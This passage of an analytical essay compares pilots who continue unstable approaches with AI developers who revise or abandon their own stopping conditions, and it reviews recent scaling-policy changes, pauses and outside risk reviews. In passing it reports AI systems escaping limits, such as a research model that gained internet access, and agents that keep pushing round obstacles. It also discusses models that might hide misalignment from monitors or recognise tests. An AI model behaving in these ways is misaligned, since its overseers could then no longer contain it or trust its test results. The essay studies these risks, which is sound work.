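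Newer data have not settled this. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a programme coordinated by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes a common definition tested on about 1.4 million flights. An approach counted as unstable if it showed three warning signs above 500 feet or one below. The programme's experts found that a sink-rate limit of 1,000 feet a minute, held for three seconds, gave too many false alarms, although the foundation's rule uses the same 1,000-foot figure. But the guidance covers how to detect unstable approaches, not how crews responded to them. A search found no newer measurement of crews' responses, and *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a column in the aviation magazine AIN, still puts the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around at 3% to 5%.

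### Why pilots continue

Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots about the last time they had gone around or landed from an unstable approach. About half had done both in the past five years, and the researchers chose at random which event these pilots described. This makes the two groups comparable, though the events were about three years old on average and memories may have faded.

Pilots who continued rated the risk at 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who went around. Some of that difference reflected real conditions, because the pilots who went around had more often met windshear, poor visibility or a slippery runway. But those who continued also tended to agree, looking back, that they should not have. This looks more like the misreading found in the simulator studies than like Staw's theory of self-justification, which would suggest that pilots would defend their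 decisions.

Many pilots also considered the limits unrealistic. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, asked 1,754 of them when they would personally go around. At 1,000 feet, more than 80% saw no need to go around if they were 10 knots above the reference speed. They were stricter about the flight path, and by 500 feet only 10% would accept a larger deviation than the industry's limit. The rule also seems inconsistent, which may contribute to the problem. It lets a crew circling to land wait until 300 feet to level the wings, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that other approaches can safely be corrected at 300 feet too.

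But disbelief in the rule can't be the whole explanation. In the randomly assigned groups, pilots who continued the approach agreed with their company's policy almost as much as pilots who went around (4.2 and 4.3 out of six), and were equally confident that they could fly a go-around. A general lack of respect for the rule may explain why so few crews obey it, but not why a pilot obeyed it on one day and broke it on another.

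Pilots also had little to fear from breaking the go-around rule. Fewer than half said their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach. Smith and colleagues found that companies typically responded with neither clear criticism nor clear support. They call the result normalization of deviance, meaning that people come to treat rule-breaking as normal when nobody objects and nothing goes wrong.

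The most useful finding may be about colleagues. Among pilots who went around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who continued. If those shares held for all 4,000 unstable approaches in the example, the numbers would be roughly as follows:

| | Broken off | Continued | Share broken off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone prompted a go-around | 67 | 504 | 12% |
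| Nobody did | 53 | 3,376 | 1.5% |

A prompt from a colleague would be associated with an eightfold increase in go-arounds. Colleagues probably speak up more when an approach is worse, so the prompt itself may cause only part of that increase. Crews would still ignore the prompt seven times out of eight.

Fewer than half of the pilots who continued had discussed going around. Blajev and Curtis think that in most of those crews nobody decided to continue. They recommend that the pilot monitoring the approach call out "stabilized" or "not stabilized" at fixed heights on every flight. If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence could mean that all is well, that nobody noticed, or that the first officer is afraid to contradict the captain.

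### What managers knew

Airline managers could have corrected much of this, but few knew about it. Only 128 qualified for the survey's final sample, and Blajev and Curtis took the poor response as a sign that managers were disengaged. About a third claimed to know how often crews across the industry obeyed the rule. Those who gave a figure estimated 20% on average, and managers who estimated the rate at their own airline put it at 34%.

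Nearly all of their airlines had a program for analysing flight data, so the evidence was available. But if a program reports only multiple breaches, managers don't see the smaller ones, and pilots learn that the company doesn't mind them. The managers who saw a serious risk were also more likely to say that they could only recommend changes, not make them. An AI company could have the same problem if the staff who track its safety tests have no authority over training.

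### The danger of continuing

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (Safety Notice SN-2026/008, 4 August 2026) reports that more crews are continuing unstable approaches. The authority's data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that continuing makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely, presumably compared with a stable approach. Most of these events are hard landings, landings too far down the runway or tail strikes, rather than aircraft leaving the runway.

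Even with such a large ratio, nearly every landing can end well. Suppose that one stable approach in 10,000 leads to an adverse event, and that continuing an unstable one is 90 times as risky. The 3,880 continued approaches would produce about 35 events, compared with about 10 from the 96,000 stable approaches, yet more than 99% of the continued approaches would end without an adverse event. This is why the authority calls the practice "insidious". The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation registered no accidents or serious incidents in its 2024 figures on unstable approaches, although pilots corrected a third of them rather late.

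The ratio also compares unstable approaches with stable ones, while a crew already on an unstable approach has to choose between landing and going around. About one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running short of fuel. If crews obeyed the rule on all 4,000 unstable approaches, they would have about 400 such outcomes instead of 12. Most would presumably be far less serious than an accident. The rate might also fall with practice, since a short-haul pilot goes around only once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years.

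Accident records don't show whether it is safer to go around or to continue an unstable approach. Crews had started a go-around in 17% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997, well above the 3% for ordinary unstable approaches. But crews probably go around most often when they are already in serious trouble, so the higher rate is not good evidence that going around is dangerous.

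Blajev and Curtis estimate that a decision to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% that a go-around could have avoided. In their summary, however, the 83% refers only to runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. Excursions make up about a third of accidents, so on that reading the estimate would be about 27%. They also cite an analysis that puts the preventable share of approach and landing accidents above 80%, so the 54% may be right, but it depends on judgements that analysts made after the accidents.

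### A later and simpler limit

If pilots ignore a rule because it is too strict, an obvious remedy is to relax it. Blajev and Curtis proposed checks at 1,000 and 500 feet, where crews could still correct the approach, and a compulsory go-around at 300 feet if they had not done so. The foundation's reviewers wanted an in-service trial before adopting the proposal.

Campbell, Zaal and colleagues tested the idea for the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, using 60 airline pilots in full flight simulators. In the first two experiments, the pilots had to land however bad the approach was, so the researchers could see how each kind of instability affected the landing. Landings were about as good when pilots started correcting at 300 feet as at 500 feet, but clearly worse when they started at 100 feet. A 300-foot limit therefore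 seems nearly as safe as a 500-foot one, at least in a simulator with no passengers or schedule.

In a third experiment, 24 of the pilots tried a shorter set of limits at 300 feet, covering speed, flight path and ground-proximity warnings. Fourteen found them acceptable, but half wanted to change the height, and many of those who objected preferred 500 or 1,000 feet. In the first experiment, 34 of the 36 pilots said they were satisfied with their own airline's limits. Their satisfaction seems inconsistent with the idea that pilots break the rule mainly because they think it is too strict. Perhaps pilots approve of a strict rule in general and make exceptions when they are the ones landing.

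Some of the Boeing 737 crews landed after missing the new speed limit by a knot or two, and their landings were indistinguishable from stable ones. Any exact limit produces narrow violations like these, and the students in Liang's experiments also found narrow violations easy to excuse. Campbell and colleagues suggest allowing momentary deviations if the crew corrects them by 300 feet. That could make the rule more credible, but someone would have to judge what counts as momentary.

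The Civil Aviation Authority is more cautious about lower limits, warning that letting crews stabilize later in clear weather may encourage rushed approaches and leave less time to go around. In Blajev and Curtis's review of 64 go-arounds, crews delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases and 8% of the moderate-risk ones. The sample was not random, but the difference suggests that a limit can be too late as well as too strict.

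### Airlines that do comply

A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews obeyed the rule nearly 100% of the time. Blajev and Curtis do not name the airlines, explain how they achieved this or check their figures, so these reports are weak evidence for any particular remedy. But if the claim is true, low compliance is not inevitable.

Blajev and Curtis would start with automatic warnings of unstable approaches, which they think could be the most effective single measure. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. The proposals are sensible, but the study did not compare airlines that had adopted them with those that had not.

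### What carries over to AI

The go-around rule suggests that a written condition is not enough on its own. Unlike the executives who chose their own stopping rules, pilots work under a rule that someone else set, and they still break it about 97% of the times it applies. An AI developer that adopts a stopping condition from an outside body would still need someone to notice each breach and act on it.

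The low figure does not justify a vaguer rule. If airlines had only told pilots to land when it was safe, nobody could have calculated how often crews ignored the instruction. The rule may also have most of its effect before the aircraft reaches the limit. Pilots know they must be stable by 500 or 1,000 feet, which gives them a reason to slow down earlier, and about 96% of approaches are stable. Nobody has compared this rate with the rate on similar flights without a rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. A laboratory that must stop training if its monitoring fails a test might similarly improve the monitoring well before the test.

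Some differences suggest that AI developers would follow written stopping conditions less reliably than pilots do. A go-around usually uses some extra fuel and causes a short delay, whereas a company that halts a large training run could lose a great deal of money and its lead over competitors. Pilots also share the danger because they are on board the aircraft, while most of the people a dangerous AI system could harm have no say in whether the company stops.

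The difference in frequency makes the comparison harder to interpret. Airliners land thousands of times a day, so pilots have many chances to learn that breaking the rule is usually harmless. A laboratory might reach its stopping condition only once or twice, so bad habits would have less time to form. But it would also have no compliance rate to monitor, little evidence about whether it had set the right limit, and no practice at stopping. It could get some practice by deliberately halting a small training run, much as pilots rehearse go-arounds in a simulator.

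The way the rule handles exceptions may be its most transferable part. The Civil Aviation Authority lets a captain continue an unstable approach, but expects the captain to have identified a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, that makes going around riskier. Pressure to keep to the schedule does not count. An AI company could likewise require anyone who wants to train past a limit to state in writing what danger stopping would create. It could refuse to accept money already spent or a competitor's progress as a reason.

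## How AI developers have treated their own plans and stopping conditions

Unlike airline pilots, who can't change the go-around rule and so ignore it if they dislike it, AI developers write their own rules and can revise them. Their record therefore includes how they changed their rules as well as whether they followed them. A company might follow a failing plan for too long, as critics of detailed plans expect. It might also drop a sound commitment once it becomes a burden, or change one after learning that the original was a mistake.

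### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The original matched each level of danger with a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if models improve faster than safeguards.

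The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes it possible to follow the promise from there:

| Version | Promise about pausing | Related changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Tests every three months |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Don't train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | Tests every six months, no longer fixed in advance |
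| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in situations that depend on competitors | Public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same, but Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances | Clearer threshold for automated research |
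| 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | Same | Trustees can request outside review; revised threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same | Narrower threshold for automated research |

Anthropic left the promise itself in place until 2026 but loosened some of the details. In October 2024 it admitted on its website to small breaches during the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that this had made little difference to safety, doubled the interval between tests, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Relaxing a deadline just after missing it looks bad, but the stated reason, that a three-month cycle made teams test often instead of thoroughly, is plausible.

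Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

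Neither situation is likely to arise often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), so a clear lead would be unusual. Strong evidence about every competitor is also hard to get. If Anthropic were 80% sure of each of four competitors, and those judgements were independent, it would be only 41% sure of all four.

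Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It told Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is a better reason than money already spent, because stopping achieves less if rivals carry on, which lowers the value of the best alternative. But Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Developers can also always use competition as an excuse, so a good stopping rule would normally exclude it.

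Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepts that it was easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A less forgiving commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

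Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed the change, and the board approved it. The company dropped a commitment under competitive pressure, and nobody involved was clinging to a written plan. Anthropic gave its reasons openly and may have been right to drop the commitment. The episode still suggests that a company's promise to stop is weakest when stopping would hurt its business.

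### A four-year plan that lasted ten months

OpenAI's Superalignment programme ended much sooner. In July 2023 the company announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use many copies of it to do the rest of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

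Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. The company described this as spreading the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to its 20%.

There is no sign that OpenAI stopped because the research had failed. The plan seems more likely to have lost out to other priorities inside the company, whereas a critic of detailed plans would have predicted that OpenAI would persist for too long. The plan did contain one number that outsiders could use against the company, but OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years without saying how much it would provide each year, so it could always argue that the rest was still to come. A promise of 5% by the end of 2023 would have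 been much easier to check.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's more recent history is harder to classify because the company did stop, several times. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. A written stopping condition based on the old tests would not have triggered this pause.

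OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes for the August pause. One was a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The other was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached it. A model at that level, given suitable tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

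This was as close as any developer has come to a real test of a written stopping condition. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its actual response was more mixed:

- Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one at a time under tighter controls.
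- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.
- On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be critical, it added monitoring for every use of the model with tools. Some Astra work continued under the strictest security, while a significant amount stayed paused.

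The incident triggered the immediate stop, and the written threshold led to extra safeguards for one model. The two-week pause was a judgement based on both. OpenAI said it needed time to meet its own standards, and did not say its framework required the pause. Whether it kept the 2025 promise depends on whether the new controls counted as adequate, which OpenAI decided for itself. It was also rewriting the framework at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

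The company stopped again on 20 September, when it suspended training of its most advanced models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A week later OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI did not name, in either statement, a test result that had triggered the decision or would reverse it. Training resumed on 1 October.

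These pauses are evidence against a simple account of escalation. OpenAI had spent heavily on the models and had competitors close behind, yet it stopped work that was going well commercially. But it decided to stop mostly by judgement, after something had already gone wrong, and the September pause lasted less than two weeks. Judgement may have worked better than the written tests in July, when the tests missed the problem, but relying on it is less reassuring when a danger gives no visible warning.

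OpenAI has since turned some of this into standing procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described full safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe, as a goal. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

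The required reviews may matter more than the speed of the switch. Blajev and Curtis thought that most crews who continued an unstable approach had never decided to continue. A developer that must approve each stage at least has to decide whether to continue.

An OpenAI rule from August comes closer to a go-around. When the company's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous. The rule is well designed on paper, but so was the airlines' rule, and judging whether this one works requires knowing how often the teams actually pause.

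### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, but later did pause alone. In August, according to Axios, it had argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He attributed the delay to a higher standard that the company had recently adopted, and said that no safety incident had caused it.

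Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the six weeks applied to the release of a finished model, but Amodei describes delaying releases as a separate measure. Anthropic was holding back some releases until it had better systems for detecting misuse. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

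Amodei added that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This is in effect a review clause with a date but no stated standard. The experiments on planning to think suggest that the clause would work better if Anthropic had also written down what progress it would require.

If Amodei is right about the competition, the six-week delay used up nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay also shows that a company can stop without a rule forcing it to, which slightly weakens the case for abandonment conditions. But without such a rule, the company can also resume whenever it likes, and a higher standard is easier to adopt when the money to meet it is available.

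### What outsiders can verify

An abandonment condition is useful to the public only if someone outside the company can tell whether it has been met. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, attempted a similar check in 2026.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

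The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Its examples, which were missing from the public version, made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. So the arrangement worked in this case, but it would be a poor safeguard against a company with something to hide.

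Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows what a reviewer has to judge. The company claims that a severe, hidden and general misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four lines of evidence, each of which makes it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether those add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much the four overlap. If the same blind spot could have affected them all, four are little better than one. An airline has no comparable problem, because it can read an aircraft's speed from a recorder.

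Automated research is harder still, because the threshold depends on something nobody can observe. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to AI doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured as the extra computing power that would have given the same gain, the doubled rate is 81-fold.

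Suppose human research runs into difficulties and would yield only a threefold improvement this year, but AI tools bring the improvement back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace of progress, since two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain. Under version 3.4 the threshold is still not crossed, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than speed up. That is fair as long as whatever is slowing the human researchers persists.

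In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much better access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to weigh it.

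The public therefore can't tell whether the threshold has been crossed, and can't see most of the evidence. Better access would help with the redactions, but to remove the ambiguity a developer would need conditions closer to the airlines' limits, such as a specified number of sabotage attempts that slip past monitoring.

### Telling learning from escalation

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, as its models were getting close to it. In February the company had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy containing it.

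A company that changes a threshold as its models approach it may be escalating its commitment, or it may only be learning. Nobody could test a nearly automated researcher in 2023, so the people who wrote the first thresholds had to guess. A model close to a threshold provides the best available evidence on whether the threshold marks a real danger, but it is also the first model for which the company would have to give up a lot to obey the threshold. Both explanations predict a change at about this time, so the timing can't show which is right.

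How often a company loosens its rules is weak evidence of plan continuation bias. If the company originally set them at its best guess, later evidence should lead it to tighten them about as often as it loosens them. But if it started out deliberately cautious, it should expect to loosen them somewhat as it learns more. Anthropic has also added some thresholds while weakening others.

A company's stated reason for moving a safety threshold is more informative than the move itself. New evidence that a capability is less dangerous than people thought is a reason to move the threshold. What the company would lose by stopping may be a reason to abandon the commitment openly, but it is not a reason to move the threshold. However, a company that wants to move a threshold can usually find a technical argument for doing so, and its staff may sincerely believe it.

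A stricter test would be whether the company is willing to keep the current model under the old threshold and apply the new one only from its next model onwards. This would lose the company only some time if it changed the threshold because it had learned something, but would defeat the purpose if it wanted to get the current model past the threshold.

Here is how the main changes fare:

| Change | Stated reason | Left the current model under the old rule? |
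|---|---|---|
| May 2025: security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Theft by such insiders adds little to the danger | No, and Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days later |
| February 2026: no promise to pause alone | Stopping alone may not make the world safer | No |
| July 2026: narrower threshold for automated research | Steady progress is not runaway progress | No, and the August risk report covered models from a week later |

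None of them passes, but that doesn't prove escalation, since nobody had asked Anthropic to wait. The reasons it gave in 2025 and July 2026 were about the danger, and METR's judgement that the risk was low gives Anthropic some support. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was struggling to rule out the research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6, and it responded cautiously by publishing the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

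Under the test, a developer with a mistaken threshold would sometimes hold up a safe model, just as a strict stopping rule ends some sound projects. The developer could make this less common by letting an outside reviewer grant exceptions based on evidence about the danger. The test isn't needed for the November delay, because Anthropic had raised its standard and applied it to the next model immediately.

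### Changing the plan while keeping the goal

Most of the plans and commitments that developers have written down have proved easy to change. OpenAI abandoned a four-year programme within a year, and Anthropic rewrote its central promise. Developers still intend to build more capable AI, and Axios wrote of the two companies in August that "neither is stopping." The crew at Little Rock was similarly willing to change how they landed while remaining committed to landing.

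*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says when Anthropic would give up the goal. It argues for continuing on the grounds that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it is possible to build it safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But this depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they are the people most likely to misread the evidence. The statement doesn't specify any observation that would lead them to stop. Anthropic could turn it into an abandonment condition by naming a result that would change its mind, such as repeated failure to detect planted flaws in its most capable models.

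Persisting with the goal is not necessarily a mistake. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. But if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei partly about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than the American lead, and thinks a slowdown within one country could not provide enough time.

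Some published goals have worked well. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as effectively as all the outside participants in its bug bounties, which reward people for finding such flaws. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, described how it would compare the two, and rated its confidence "moderate". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it succeeded in October. Anthropic assessed its own result, and it chose a goal that it expected to reach. Still, a dated prediction like this makes failure visible, and there is no sign that writing it down made anyone inflexible.

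### How the setting differs from a cockpit or a firm

The research on pilots and managers was a reasonable place to look for the two biases, but AI developers face a different combination of pressures:

| | Airline crew | Firm with a failing project | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you stop | The flight lands later or elsewhere | A rival may win the market | A rival may build the same dangerous system |
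| Who has money at stake | The airline | Owners and lenders | Investors, often on a very large scale |
| Evidence | Instruments and set limits | Accounts and forecasts | Disputed tests, which a model may recognize |
| Practice at stopping | Regular, in simulators | Occasional | A few pauses, mostly in 2026 |
| Worst mistake | Loss of the aircraft | Bankruptcy | Possibly irreversible harm to everyone |

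Competition makes it hard to classify an AI developer's decision to continue as a bias. Shoreham's owners could have stopped building in 1975 without worrying that someone else would finish the reactor with worse safety equipment. An AI company has to worry that a less careful rival will carry on if it stops, so each company's persistence gives the others a reason to persist. They could all respond sensibly to one another and still reach an outcome none of them wanted, which better self-discipline at a single company wouldn't prevent.

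Amodei prefers regulation. Johnson reports that he would like the government to be able to block the training or release of models that lack matching safeguards, and a federal centre to decide when a pause is warranted. This would take the decision away from the people with most to lose, which Boulding and colleagues' experiments suggest would help, and it would also bind competitors.

Investors might be less of an obstacle to pausing than they seem. Umphres found that observers rated people who carried on with a failing project as more competent, which suggests that markets would punish a company for stopping. However, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have seen the delay as a sign that the models were powerful. They might react differently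 to a pause without an end date.

The combination of ambiguous evidence and irreversible mistakes is probably the most dangerous difference. Pilots and managers who misread a situation usually find out, and others can learn from their mistakes. A developer whose model hid its misalignment might get several reassuring results and only one bad one, too late to act on. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly followed problems that were visible and could still be contained, and Anthropic's delay in November did not follow an incident. Both companies' records are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a faint sign of hidden danger.

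### Escalation in AI systems

AI systems may soon make some of these decisions, or at least advise on them. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the company's risk assessment and included the review in its August risk report. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If those systems escalate commitment as people do, handing them the decisions would not remove the bias.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested language models for escalation of commitment in 2025, using 6,500 trials of a version of Staw's investment task. When a model made the investment decisions alone or advised someone else on them, it mostly weighed costs against benefits and showed little escalation. But when models had to deliberate together, they escalated in 46% of trials if one had authority over the other, and in 99% if they were equals.

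Pressure also affected the model's decisions. In the last experiment, the researchers put it under both organizational and personal pressure, and it gave the failing division an average of 69% of the money, close to the 66% given by Staw's students who had picked a failing division themselves.

As in the original experiment, a large allocation is not clearly a mistake. The models had very likely seen descriptions of Staw's experiment in training. They may have recognized the simple version as a test with a known right answer, and done worse when the pressures disguised it. Current models are well ahead of those from 2025 and could be better or worse in this respect.

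The result for equals is still a warning for anyone planning to have several copies of a model review a safety plan. The copies may agree unanimously only because they talked one another into continuing, and their agreement could be mistaken for strong evidence. It would be safer to have each copy give its judgement before seeing the others', and to give at least one copy only the test results and the stopping condition, without the project's history.

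Long-running agents might show a different kind of persistence. OpenAI found that the persistence that helps such models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of that trade-off. An agent may keep looking for a way round an obstacle because training rewarded it for finishing, rather than because it is protecting a past investment. Its behaviour would still resemble that of a flight crew pressing on towards the runway, and a plan that relies on such agents would need a way to stop them that does not depend on their agreement.

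## When the hazard outweighs the value of detail, with a worked example

Whether a developer should write a detailed plan depends on how much the detail would help and how much harm it would do by making the developer slower to abandon the plan. Nobody has measured either for an AI laboratory, but working through rough numbers can show which facts matter most.

### Comparing the three kinds of plan

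Suppose a laboratory's plan rests on one central assumption. Let *p* be the chance that the assumption is false, and *s* the chance that, if it is false, evidence of this appears in time to act on it. If the evidence appears, the laboratory acts on it with probability *a*. If it carries on anyway, it incurs a loss *L*. Detail in the plan has a benefit *B*, such as improving coordination or helping critics catch flaws before work starts.

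The laboratory avoids the loss only if the failure shows and someone acts, so its expected loss is *pL*(1 − *sa*). A detailed plan is therefore worse than a general one if

*pL* × (*sa* for the general plan − *sa* for the detailed plan) > *B*.

Critics of detail think it lowers *a*, because people cling to what they have written. Defenders think it raises *s*, because a specific plan is easier to prove wrong. Both could be right. In the table below, *p* is 0.4 and *L* is 100. All the numbers are invented for illustration, and the expected losses leave out *B*:

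| Plan | *s* | *a* | *sa* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 32.0 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 33.0 |
| Detailed with exits | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.315 | 27.4 |

The hazard of detail causes a loss of 1.0 here, even though detail halves the chance that the laboratory acts on bad news. If exits raise that chance to 0.45, the detailed plan does better than the general one by 4.6. But exits can also end a sound plan. If they add a 5% chance of doing so when the assumption is true, and ending the plan loses 20, the gain falls by 0.6 (0.6 × 0.05 × 20) to 4.0.

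Even without exits, the detailed plan would be the better choice if *B* were more than 1.0, a hundredth of the loss. Critics of a published plan could raise *B* that far just by finding enough mistakes to cut the chance of a false central assumption from 40% to 38%.

Halving *a* is also generous to the critics, because the startup founders who had worked out testable predictions gave up more often than the others.

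### What would change the answer

Leaving *B* aside, *p* and *L* affect only the size of the difference between a general and a detailed plan. The detailed plan is better if detail increases the visibility of failure by a larger factor than it reduces willingness to act. In the example, detail makes failure 1.75 times as visible but action half as likely, so the detailed plan is slightly worse. If the laboratory acted on 29% of visible failures instead of 25%, the detailed plan would be better even without exits.

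The plan with exits has more room for error, but it also depends on *a*. Once false alarms are included, it beats the general plan only if the laboratory acts on at least 31% of visible failures. Its advantage over the general plan would also disappear if exits ended a sound plan about 38% of the time.

Changing the inputs gives quite different results. A positive number here means that the plan does better than the general one, before counting *B*:

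| Situation | Detailed | Detailed with exits |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −1.0 | +4.0 |
| Failure is equally obvious under every plan (*s* = 0.7) | −7.0 | −2.0 |
| Failure is almost always hidden (*s* = 0.05) | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Laboratory acts as rarely as airline crews go around (*a* = 0.03) | +0.4 | −0.2 |

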